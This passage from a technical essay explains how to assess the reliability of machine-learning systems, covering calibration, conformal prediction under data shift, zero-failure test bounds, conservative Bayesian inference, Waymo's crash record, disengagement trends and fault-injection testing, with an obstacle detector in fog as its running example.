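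Temperature scaling works well on ordinary data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that the method cut the calibration error of ConvNeXt, a recent image classifier, from 0.094 to 0.016. ConvNeXt had been underconfident, whereas Chuan Guo and colleagues, who popularised the method for neural networks in 2017, had found the networks of their time overconfident.

To build an ensemble, developers train several networks separately, usually from different random starting points, and average their probabilities. Five networks might output 99%, 95%, 60%, 30% and 16% for a shape in fog, which averages to 60%. This exploits underspecification, because the networks disagree on unusual pictures where the training data gave little guidance, and their disagreement moves the average away from certainty. If all five learned the same shortcut, they will agree on the same wrong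 answer. An ensemble of five also needs five times the computation of a single network, and the vehicle has to finish it in time to brake.

Bayesian methods extend this idea to all possible settings of the network's parameters. They weight each setting by how well it fits the training data and prior assumptions, then average the predictions. Nobody can do this exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network many times on the same input, switching off a random selection of its units each time, and averages the results. Variational inference replaces the true distribution over parameters with a simpler, computable one. Ovadia and colleagues found variational inference promising on small images but hard to get working on larger datasets. In *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, Huang (2026) calls the reliability of Bayesian learning "empirical"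 because it is a best-effort method that does not guarantee any particular error rate.

With language models, developers can also combine the probabilities the model computes for each token (a word or part of a word) into a probability for a whole answer. This is the probability of one exact wording, so a model that almost always gives the same answer may still assign a low probability to each of the many ways of phrasing it. A user can also ask the model how confident it is, but the reply is generated text and may not match the token probabilities. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compares stated and internal confidence in two small models that answer questions about degraded images. Internal confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but stated confidence did not. Temperature scaling did not fix this, since it cannot create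 a distinction that the confidence values lack.

Training a model to be a helpful assistant can also harm its calibration. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave a calibration error of 0.007 on multiple-choice questions before this training and 0.074 after it. The model is old, but the comparison shows why developers should measure calibration again after each stage of training.

Another approach is to ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in its answers, and count how many agree. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2024) first group answers that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as agreement. This method is good at catching answers that the model makes up afresh each time, but it misses a false statement that the model learned in training and repeats in all ten answers. For an agent, testers would need a confidence estimate for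 the whole task, since each answer is only one step in it.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any model's output into a set of answers with guaranteed coverage, provided that certain assumptions hold. The simplest version is split conformal prediction. For 90% coverage with 999 examples, a developer would proceed as follows:

1. Set aside 999 examples with known answers that played no part in training.
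2. Give each example a score that is high when the model fits the true answer badly, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the cut-off. In general, with *n* examples and an allowed error rate *α*, the cut-off is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.
4. For a new input, score every possible answer and output all those whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

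If the cut-off is 0.7, the set includes every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives "obstacle" a probability of 80% and "clear" 20%, the set contains only "obstacle". If the probabilities are 60% and 40%, the set contains both.

The method also works for numerical predictions. Rueß and Burton (2022) suggest in *Safe AI* that an emergency-braking system may need confidence levels for objects' position and movement as well as their identity. For distance, the score could be the size of the model's error. If the 900th smallest error is 3 metres and the model estimates that a crate is 40 metres away, the output is a range from 37 to 43 metres.

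The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 999 examples and the new one is equally likely. Independent examples from the same conditions satisfy this. The new example's true answer isn't known yet, but the score it would get with that answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all the scores. If the rank is 900 or lower, the score is no higher than the 900th smallest of the other 999, so the set contains the true answer. The probability of this is 900/1,000, or 90%. Ties between scores can only raise it.

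The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the model. A bad model still achieves 90% coverage, but its prediction sets are larger, and Huang warns that they can become uninformative. For example, the set "obstacle or clear" is always correct but doesn't help the vehicle.

The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 999 examples that the developer might have drawn. The cut-off from any one set will usually have a true coverage between 88% and 92%. The developer needs many more examples for very high coverage, such as at least 9,999 for 99.99% (at most 1 miss in 10,000). With fewer, the position calculated in step 3 is beyond the end of the list, and the only valid output is the set of all possible answers.

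### Why overall coverage does not protect rare conditions

Suppose the obstacle detector's sets contain the true answer in 90.9% of encounters in clear weather but never in fog. If 1% of encounters happen in fog, overall coverage is 0.99 × 90.9%, or about 90%, as the guarantee requires. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give a medical example in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. A doctor's predicted ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for no patient under 25, if they are right often enough for older patients.

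Earlier researchers had proved that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual input, except in a trivial sense. Barber and colleagues restate the result for numerical predictions, showing that a method with this guarantee must output ranges of infinite average length at almost every input, apart from inputs that recur exactly. This is because a particular foggy picture will almost certainly never have appeared before. Unless we assume that similar pictures have similar answers, no amount of data can rule out that this picture is an exception.

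Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, that coverage should hold in every group above a certain size, however the group is defined. A crude way to get 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 1% of encounters is to aim for 99.9% coverage overall. Even if every miss falls within one such group, the misses amount to 0.1% of all encounters and so to at most 10% of the group. This makes the ranges much wider. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better if it must protect every possible group.

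The result does not apply if developers name the groups in advance. They could calculate one cut-off from foggy examples and another from clear ones, each with its own 90% guarantee. Collecting 999 foggy examples would take about 100,000 ordinary encounters, and a separate 99.99% guarantee for fog would take about a million. The vehicle must also detect fog when it makes the prediction, and someone must already have identified fog as a group that needs protection.

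Researchers have since found compromises that are consistent with the impossibility result. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes methods that relax the individual guarantee or add assumptions, for example that the scores come from a mixture of several distributions.

### Repairs for shifted data

If the detector moves to the mountain road where 20% of encounters happen in fog, exchangeability fails. In the example above, coverage drops to 0.8 × 90.9%, or about 73%, although the model and the cut-off are unchanged.

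Weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019, corrects for such a change. It weights each held-out example by how common that kind of input is in the new conditions relative to the old ones. On the mountain road, a foggy example would get a weight of 20%/1% = 20, and a clear one 80%/99%, or about 0.8. The developer has to know these ratios or estimate them from inputs collected on the new road. About ten of the 999 examples are foggy, so those ten would carry a fifth of the total weight, and the cut-off could be wrong if they happened to be unrepresentative. If the old data contained no foggy examples, weighting could not correct for the fog.

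The weights also assume that only the mix of inputs has changed, not the probability of each answer for a given input. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) describes a different kind of change, in which the input contains less information about the answer. In dense fog, for example, a model that classifies the washed-out image as an empty road needs to become less certain. Most studies of shifted data concern cases where the original link between input and answer still holds.

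Some methods handle an unknown mix of familiar conditions. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) trains a second model to estimate which condition a new input comes from, and weights the held-out examples accordingly. The second model can be imperfect, but for the guarantee to hold, its estimated probabilities must be right on average within each possible mix of conditions. Another version, which needs no condition labels, gives more weight to held-out examples whose internal representations in the model are similar to the new input's. This works only if similar representations reflect a shared condition.

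Wang and colleagues tested the methods on 100 different mixes of 26 image categories, with a target of 95% coverage. Standard conformal prediction fell short on some mixes. A cautious alternative designed for the hardest category always reached the target, but its prediction sets were much larger than necessary. The methods with labelled conditions reached 95% on every mix without such oversized sets, and the version without labels did so on most. All the test mixes contained only categories present in the held-out data, so the experiment did not test how the methods perform under conditions missing from that data.

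Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about how the data change. It adjusts the allowed error rate after each prediction:

new rate = old rate + *γ* × (target error rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last set left out the true answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and *γ* = 0.01, each miss lowers the rate by 0.009, and each success raises it by 0.001. After twelve misses in a row, the rate drops below zero and the detector outputs both answers every time. Over a long period, the share of misses must approach 10%, however the weather changes. However, the vehicle must receive the true answer soon after each prediction, and it could miss twelve obstacles before the detector starts outputting both answers. The method suits forecasts such as tomorrow's electricity demand, where the true value always becomes known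 and a single error is tolerable.

### How well uncertainty estimates hold up under shift

Ovadia and colleagues made the first large comparison in 2019. They distorted pictures in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, each at five strengths. The table shows the calibration error across these 80 distortions for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

| Method | Best quarter of distortions at or below | Median | Worst quarter at or above |
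|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method got worse as the distortions got stronger, and good calibration on ordinary pictures did not usually carry over to distorted ones. Ensembles held up best, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. On data about clicks on advertisements, however, plain softmax had a lower median error (0.097) than ensembles (0.100) or temperature scaling (0.113). On a task that included DNA from unfamiliar bacteria, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was at least 90%.

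Newer image models can become better calibrated when the data shifts. Hekler and colleagues found that the calibration error of three recent designs fell by 0.022 to 0.037 when they moved from ImageNet to a newly collected version of it, while the error of older designs rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The recent models start out underconfident, and shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, so the two effects partly cancel. The smaller error doesn't mean that the models recognise unfamiliar pictures. Temperature scaling removes the initial underconfidence, which then no longer offsets the effect of shift. At the strongest level of distortion, the error of one recent model, EVA, was 0.034 higher with recalibration than without it.

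Artificial distortions may be a poor guide to real changes, such as a new hospital scanner or a different country. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with real changes, including mammograms, tissue samples and wildlife photographs. Ensembles whose members started from foundation models, large networks with broad prior training, gave the best results. Adding irrelevant pictures of textures to the data for temperature scaling, about a tenth as many as the ordinary examples, improved the calibration of single models but often worsened that of ensembles. Better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on ordinary data, so a developer may have to choose which conditions matter more.

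The closest published parallel to the obstacle detector in fog comes from satellite images. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image networks on satellite images with simulated cloud. Some of the networks were pretrained on satellite images and others on ordinary photographs. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under full cover. Some of this loss is unavoidable because cloud hides the ground, but a network can still report low confidence. Almost every network instead became overconfident, and calibration errors under full cover ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. The networks pretrained on satellite images were more overconfident than the others.

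The usual remedies did not reliably improve calibration. Temperature scaling on clear images left the satellite networks' calibration error under moderate cloud almost unchanged, at 0.403 compared with 0.400 before. Using a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method, for the final classification step roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images. Ensembles helped somewhat under moderate cloud but made calibration worse under full cover in at least one network. Each ensemble consisted of five simple classifiers that all used the same network's description of the image, whereas Ovadia and colleagues had trained ten complete networks. If cloud corrupts the shared description, all five classifiers receive the same corrupted input, which is probably one reason for the weaker result.

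The confidence scores lost their calibration and also their ability to separate correct predictions from errors. On clear images, discarding the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy on the rest, but under heavier cloud the average gain shrank to zero. A system that referred only its low-confidence predictions for review would have kept many of its errors. Lehmann and colleagues suggest looking for signs of shift in the network's internal representation instead, though they did not test whether this would restore calibration.

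Their networks had fixed parameters except in the final classifier, and the cloud was artificial, so a fully retrained network might do better under real cloud. Some newer training methods look promising. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that its method had a lower calibration error than most alternatives at every level of distortion on two sets of small images, and kept a fine-tuned language model well calibrated on unfamiliar question sets. Independent tests in conditions like fog would be stronger evidence than the paper's own comparison.

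A developer cannot avoid such tests by picking the network with the best calibration on clear images. Lehmann and colleagues ranked their 16 networks by calibration on clear images and again under moderate cloud. The agreement between the two rankings was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

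## What a record of successful tests can show

Finding every obstacle in 10,000 test encounters does not show that the obstacle detector meets its requirement of at most 1 miss in 10,000. A detector with a true miss rate of 1 in 10,000 would find every obstacle in such a test 37% of the time, and one with twice that miss rate would do so 14% of the time. Testers need a longer run to show that the detector meets the requirement, and they can calculate how long it must be.

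### The zero-failure bound

If a system fails with probability *p* in each encounter and the encounters are independent, the probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For small *p* this is very close to e^(−*np*). Testers set it equal to 5% and solve for *p*:

e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* successful tests and no failures, testers can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the obstacle detector fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters, they would need about 30,000 encounters without a failure, or about 46,000 for 99% confidence.

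The 95% means that a detector that misses more than 1 in 10,000 will pass the test at most 5% of the time. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) stress in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this is very different from a 95% probability that the detector is good enough. Suppose a company tests 100 designs, of which 95 miss slightly more than the limit allows and 5 are nearly perfect. About 5 of the bad designs will pass by luck, along with the 5 good ones, so a design that has passed is only about 50% likely to meet the requirement.

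A good detector can also fail this test. One that misses 1 in 20,000 encounters, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 without a miss. Testers can improve its chance of passing by running a longer test and allowing some misses. Allowing one miss requires e^(−*np*) × (1 + *np*) = 0.05, which gives *np* ≈ 4.74, or about 47,400 encounters.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing at 1 miss in 20,000 | Chance of passing at 1 miss in 100,000 |
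|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 105,100 | 57% | over 99% |

Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan for 30,000 encounters but extend the test to 47,400 after one miss, a detector exactly at the limit will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Starting again after every failure is worse, because even if the developer's repairs achieve nothing, a detector at the limit is more likely than not to pass at least once in fourteen attempts.

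### What counts as an encounter

The formula treats the encounters as independent. Suppose the testers reach 30,000 encounters by driving past 300 crates a hundred times each, and the detector either always finds a given crate or always misses it. They then have only 300 independent encounters, and the formula gives a miss rate of 3/300, or 1 in 100.

All the encounters must also involve the same detector. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires testers to run all the tests that support a reliability claim on the same version of the software. Strictly, a developer who changes the network after 20,000 encounters has to start counting from zero.

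Finally, analysts have to decide which encounters were failures. This is easy when the vehicle hits a crate, but harder when it brakes and there is no collision. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) points out that a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if the vehicle had driven on, usually in a simulator, and the answer depends on how the simulator models other road users.

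### What an average hides

A detector that misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 in fog and none in clear weather has an overall miss rate of 1 in 100,000 when 1% of encounters happen in fog. In 30,000 encounters it will miss 0.3 obstacles on average, so it will pass the zero-failure test about 74% of the time (e^−0.3).

The test gave the right result, because the requirement limits the average miss rate and this detector's average is a tenth of that limit. But in fog its miss rate is ten times the limit. On the mountain road, where 20% of encounters are foggy, it would miss 1 obstacle in 5,000, twice the limit.

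About 300 of the 30,000 test encounters will be foggy. If the detector finds the obstacle in all of them, the testers can conclude only that its miss rate in fog is probably below 1 in 100. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need 30,000 foggy encounters, which would take about 3 million encounters in total if 1% are foggy. They can avoid most of that driving by seeking out or creating fog, provided that it resembles the fog on the road.

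### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

A test fleet can feasibly complete thirty thousand encounters. Aircraft controls would need far more testing, because the usual target is a probability of catastrophic failure of around one in a billion per flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours. A single copy would have to run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years. Even then, one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

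Developers can also try to extrapolate from the bugs they have already fixed. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the failure rate as it falls with each repair. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment with six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But rarer bugs take longer to appear, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug needed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates also depend on a curve fitted to a handful of early bugs still holding for the last ones, which nobody could check.

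Testing can be practical for a system that receives inputs rarely but processes them quickly. If it receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the tests take 1.3 years. But flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, and systems that act less often usually need longer to process each input.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument. If an assessor considers every possible miss rate equally likely before testing, then after *n* successes and no misses, the probability of *m* more successes in a row is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). A detector that has handled 30,000 encounters without a miss therefore has only a 50% chance of handling the next 30,000 without one. For a 99% chance, it would need a record of about 3 million encounters without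 a miss. As a rule of thumb, a clean record supports confident predictions only about future periods much shorter than the record itself.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but also notes that extreme reliability is very difficult to show this way.

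Engineers can evidently build systems that are more reliable than any feasible test could show in advance. Strigini (2025) recalls that in the 1980s Bev Littlewood began asking how Airbus could claim to have met its target for computer-controlled flight, a one-in-a-billion probability of catastrophic failure per flight. Scheduled air travel has nonetheless been remarkably safe. Strigini advises writing out the probability argument in full, because this can expose a claim as outlandish and reveal a more modest one that the evidence could support.

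### How prior evidence reduces the tests needed

The zero-failure bound leaves out what engineers knew before the test. In a Bayesian assessment, they express that knowledge as a prior distribution, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate, and then update it with the test results. But nobody knows enough to justify a whole distribution. If engineers pick a convenient curve, its shape adds assumptions they did not intend, and a test with no failures will do little to correct them.

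Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Zhao and colleagues need only a partial statement, such as 90% confidence that the detector misses no more than 1 obstacle in a million. Infinitely many priors agree with this statement, and the method uses whichever leads to the least favourable conclusion. When there have been no misses, that prior puts the 90% at exactly 1 in a million and the other 10% just above the limit of 1 in 10,000, where a bad detector is hardest to catch. If *θ* is the prior confidence, *ε* the ambitious target and *p* the required limit, the probability that the detector meets the requirement after *n* successes is at least:

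*θ*e^(−*nε*) / (*θ*e^(−*nε*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*np*))

The table shows how many faultless encounters the obstacle detector then needs to reach 95%.

| Prior confidence in at most 1 miss in a million | Faultless encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51,900 |
| 50% | 29,700 |
| 80% | 15,700 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row shows the main objection to the method. An assessor who is already 95% confident doesn't have to test anything, so the result comes entirely from the prior. One of the researchers who applied the method to driving concedes much of the point in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, saying that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on prior confidence. The reply is that ignoring prior knowledge is also unrealistic, since no company builds a vehicle without taking precautions.

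How convincing the reply is depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulations, the record of similar systems, and above all the verification of safety subsystems that don't rely on machine learning. Engineers know how to check a simple unit that stops the vehicle when a radar detects something close ahead, and they have decades of experience with how often such checks are wrong. Nobody has a comparable record for neural networks in fog. A developer who claims 90% confidence in a network's one-in-a-million miss rate is claiming something a hundred times stronger than the requirement.

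A strong prior also makes a failure more damaging. Suppose the detector misses one obstacle, the assessor had 90% prior confidence, and the best miss rate that the hardware allows is 1 in 100 million. The least favourable prior now puts the 90% at that best rate. A detector that good would almost never miss, so the miss is strong evidence that the detector is bad. The detector then needs about 100,000 encounters with only that one miss, more than twice as many as in the classical test. An assessor who kept the 90% at 1 in a million, the cautious choice when there were no misses, would require only about 54,000. Zhao and colleagues warn that naive attempts at caution can produce over-optimism in this way.

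Salako and Muhammad found a similar problem with failure records. Many logs record that a system failed but not whether it missed a hazard or raised a false alarm. They proved bounds for both kinds of record and showed that an assessor who uses the less detailed kind conservatively can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. This could happen if engineers had expected occasional needless stops but thought missed obstacles nearly impossible. Four misses should then reduce their confidence far more than four needless stops would, but the log shows only four failures in either case.

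Salako and Muhammad describe methods that relax the rule that every software change resets the count. These methods carry over some of the evidence from an earlier version if the assessor can justify assuming that the change was an improvement. They also describe "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys a few vehicles for a short time and expands only as safe operation justifies it. This is consistent with the statistics, because a short record without failures does support a prediction about an even shorter period.

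### The miles needed to compare cars with human drivers

In the United States, there were 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock put this rate into the zero-failure formula in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report. They found that autonomous cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

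Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer, because testers have to tell two similar rates apart. If the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than human drivers', they would need to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving before selling the cars.

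For RAND's target, conservative Bayesian inference with 90% prior confidence in a death rate a hundred times lower would reduce the 275 million miles to about 69 million. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Peter Bishop, 2016) suggested a simpler approach, counting crashes instead of deaths. Crashes are so much more common that about a million miles would be enough, and seat belts and airbags will still prevent deaths in crashes whoever is driving. The argument holds as long as an autonomous car's crashes are about as deadly as a human driver's. A car that avoided nearly all minor collisions but occasionally failed to see a pedestrian while driving fast would have a low crash rate but a high death rate.

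The fleets are much larger now. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, driving 275 million miles would take about sixteen months, but 11 billion would still take more than fifty years.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of people driving in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

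| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The figures in the top row imply about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance could not plausibly explain the difference. Even if Waymo was lucky and its true rate would typically produce 8 such crashes, that would still be 86% fewer than human drivers would have had. Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, said in Waymo's June announcement that the consistency of the results across cities supported the conclusions.

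The crash data for Waymo and human drivers need adjusting before they can be compared. Police never hear about many minor crashes by human drivers, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, Waymo's advantage on injuries would still be about 74%, down from 82%. Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes for both groups. A typical crash involves nearly two vehicles, so comparing human crashes per mile with Waymo's crashed vehicles per mile would make Waymo's cars look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

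In a message to the same mailing list, Philip Koopman, who has written two books on autonomous vehicle safety, lists several ways such comparisons can mislead. For instance, a company can count only the crashes that were mostly its own fault, or compare its driving in easy conditions with a human average that includes hard ones. Waymo's figures avoid the first problem, and largely avoid the second by giving more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. They don't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. None of the cities gets much snow, so the 271 million miles provide practically no evidence about driving in snow.

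Koopman also objects to judging safety by net crash rates, because an average improvement can coexist with concentrated risks or negligent driving. Waymo's reductions vary by type of crash, with 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash. The autumn incidents in closed freeway lanes, which contributed to California's freeway ban, involved no reported collisions, so they would not have changed any number in the table.

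### What the mileage leaves out

Waymo's total is almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles, but it does not pass RAND's test, which requires no deaths and counts every death regardless of fault. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a row of vehicles waiting at a San Francisco junction, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. With one fatal event, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 578 million. Waymo doesn't publish fatal crashes as a separate category, because it says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. It counts deaths among serious injuries instead. A fair test would also need a different benchmark, since the national death rate includes motorcycles, country roads and freeways.

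Waymo's published rates can't establish how safe its cars are on freeways. Its human benchmarks exclude freeway driving, and Waymo says its own freeway mileage is too limited for a separate comparison. It doesn't say whether the 271.3 million miles include that mileage. If they do, the comparison sets a mix of city and freeway driving against human driving on city streets alone.

The record also combines every software release since the service began. Waymo argues that splitting the miles by release would weaken the statistics, and that researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' systems when they study automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how the service has affected road safety so far, but the combined record doesn't show that the next release is safe. Waymo says it relies on a separate approval process for that.

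Waymo's fleet drives 4 million miles a week, so a single software release could build up a useful record of its own. To show that it causes serious injuries less often than human drivers do, the release would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious injury, which would take the whole fleet three and a half weeks. Showing the same for deaths would take sixteen months, and Waymo would probably have replaced the release by then.

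### Trends in disengagements

Before self-driving car companies had enough driverless miles to count crashes, many observers judged them by disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode and the person behind the wheel usually takes control. California required companies testing there to report their disengagements and mileage. A steady fall in disengagements per mile looks like evidence of growing reliability.

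Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 disengagements by Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox between December 2017 and November 2019, fitting a trend to each company's monthly disengagements per mile. Waymo's slope was −0.021, a fall of about 2% a month, or 40% over two years. The fall was nearly twice its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.011, so it looked like a real if weak improvement.

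That standard error assumes that disengagements occur independently, as in a Poisson process, where the variance of the monthly counts equals their mean. The variance of Waymo's counts was about twice their mean. Disengagements may have come in clusters, for example because Waymo changed its routes or sent out different cars in some months. To allow for the extra variation, Pan and colleagues multiplied the standard error by √2.03, which raised it to 0.016. The plausible range for the slope then ran from a fall of about 5% a month to a rise of 1%, so Waymo's improvement was no longer distinguishable from zero.

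| Company | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Monthly slope | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.083 | −0.021 | 0.016 |
| Cruise | 0.120 | −0.072 | 0.012 |
| Pony AI | 0.225 | −0.146 | 0.042 |
| Zoox | 0.593 | +0.008 | 0.023 |

Waymo may still have improved despite this result, because a real fall of 2% a month could easily be lost in counts this uneven. It also had the lowest rate of the four over the whole period. Cruise and Pony AI, which started from higher rates, improved clearly even after the correction. The data are seven years old, so they are weak evidence about Waymo's present cars. But the same correction matters for any AI system whose failures come in bursts, because a developer who treats those failures as independent will be too quick to conclude that the system is improving.

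Even a well-established trend in disengagements would be weak evidence of safety. Cautious test drivers take over more often than inattentive ones, so the rate depends on the driver as well as the car. It also omits every dangerous manoeuvre in which nobody intervened. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and found them useful for planning further tests. A longer follow-up paper in 2020 argued against basing safety decisions on extrapolations from such models.

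## Searching for failures with simulation and stress tests

Instead of waiting for difficult conditions such as fog, testers can create them on a track, in edited pictures or in a simulator. A system that fails in 5% of these tests may fail far less often on the road, because the tests are deliberately difficult.

### Fixed stress sets

The simplest stress test for an image network is to add noise, blur, snow or fog to ordinary test pictures and count how many the network now gets wrong. Testers can reuse the original labels, because a photograph of a crate still shows a crate with fog added.

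In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, the best-known set of distorted images for testing image-recognition networks. It applies 15 kinds of distortion to the ImageNet test photographs, each at five strengths. For each kind, testers divide the error rate of the network being tested by that of AlexNet, a 2012 network. They then average the 15 ratios, and a lower score is better. For example, a network that misclassifies 60% of foggy pictures, where AlexNet misclassifies 80%, scores 75% for fog.

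The average shows which of two networks performs better under the listed distortions. It doesn't measure how often a network would fail in use, because it gives fog the same weight as every other distortion, however rare fog is. Results on artificial distortions are a weak guide to both accuracy and calibration under natural ones. Rohan Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks under 213 conditions in 2020 and found that robustness to artificial distortions often carried over little or not at all to natural changes in the pictures. Training the obstacle detector on artificial fog may therefore improve its score without making the vehicle safer.

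Most stress sets apply one distortion at a time. Shakhovska and colleagues warn that stresses interact, so a guarantee that holds under one may fail under two together. Testing every pair of ImageNet-C's distortions at every combination of strengths would take 2,625 versions of each picture, compared with 75 for single distortions. Testers can instead use a program to choose the combinations. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) describes DeepTest, which searches through changes in brightness, contrast, position, scale and rotation.

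DeepTest prioritizes images that raise "neuron coverage", the share of the network's units that the tests have activated. Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, argue that this measure is often hard to interpret and only weakly related to finding defects. They prefer to count which objects, movements and environmental conditions the tests have covered. For the obstacle detector, such a count might show that no test has included a crate at night in fog, a gap that a tester can understand and fill.

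### Fault injection

In fault injection, testers cause a fault on purpose and watch how the system responds. They might freeze the camera picture, cut the radar's power, delay the message to the brakes or flip a bit in the computer's memory. They record whether the vehicle detects the fault, how long that takes and whether it still stops in time.

Pan and colleagues classify error injection as a form of accelerated testing, in which engineers raise the stress on a product so that it fails sooner. Engineers can use the product more intensively, give it harder inputs or put it in a harsher environment. For some physical parts, they can use a known law to convert hours at high temperature into years of normal use, but they have no comparable law for converting a week of testing in artificial fog into years of driving. They therefore need another way to relate accelerated tests of a neural network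 to its ordinary use.

Fault injection tests measure how often the system fails once a fault is present, so estimating the failure rate in service also requires the frequency of the fault. Suppose the vehicle fails to stop in 20% of tests with a frozen camera picture, and field records show that the picture freezes in 1 encounter in 50,000. Frozen pictures then cause a miss in 1 encounter in 250,000, which uses up 4% of the obstacle detector's allowance.

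Most faults do no harm unless they come at a bad moment, so injecting faults at random can waste effort. In 2019, Saurabh Jha and colleagues built a statistical model of how faults affect a simulated car and used it to choose when to inject them. They tested two industrial driving systems and found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, whereas several weeks of random injection had found none.

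### Finding a failure and estimating how often it happens

Engineers can use the 561 faults to decide what to repair, but not to estimate how often the cars would crash. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, brings methods from several fields into a common framework for validating such systems.

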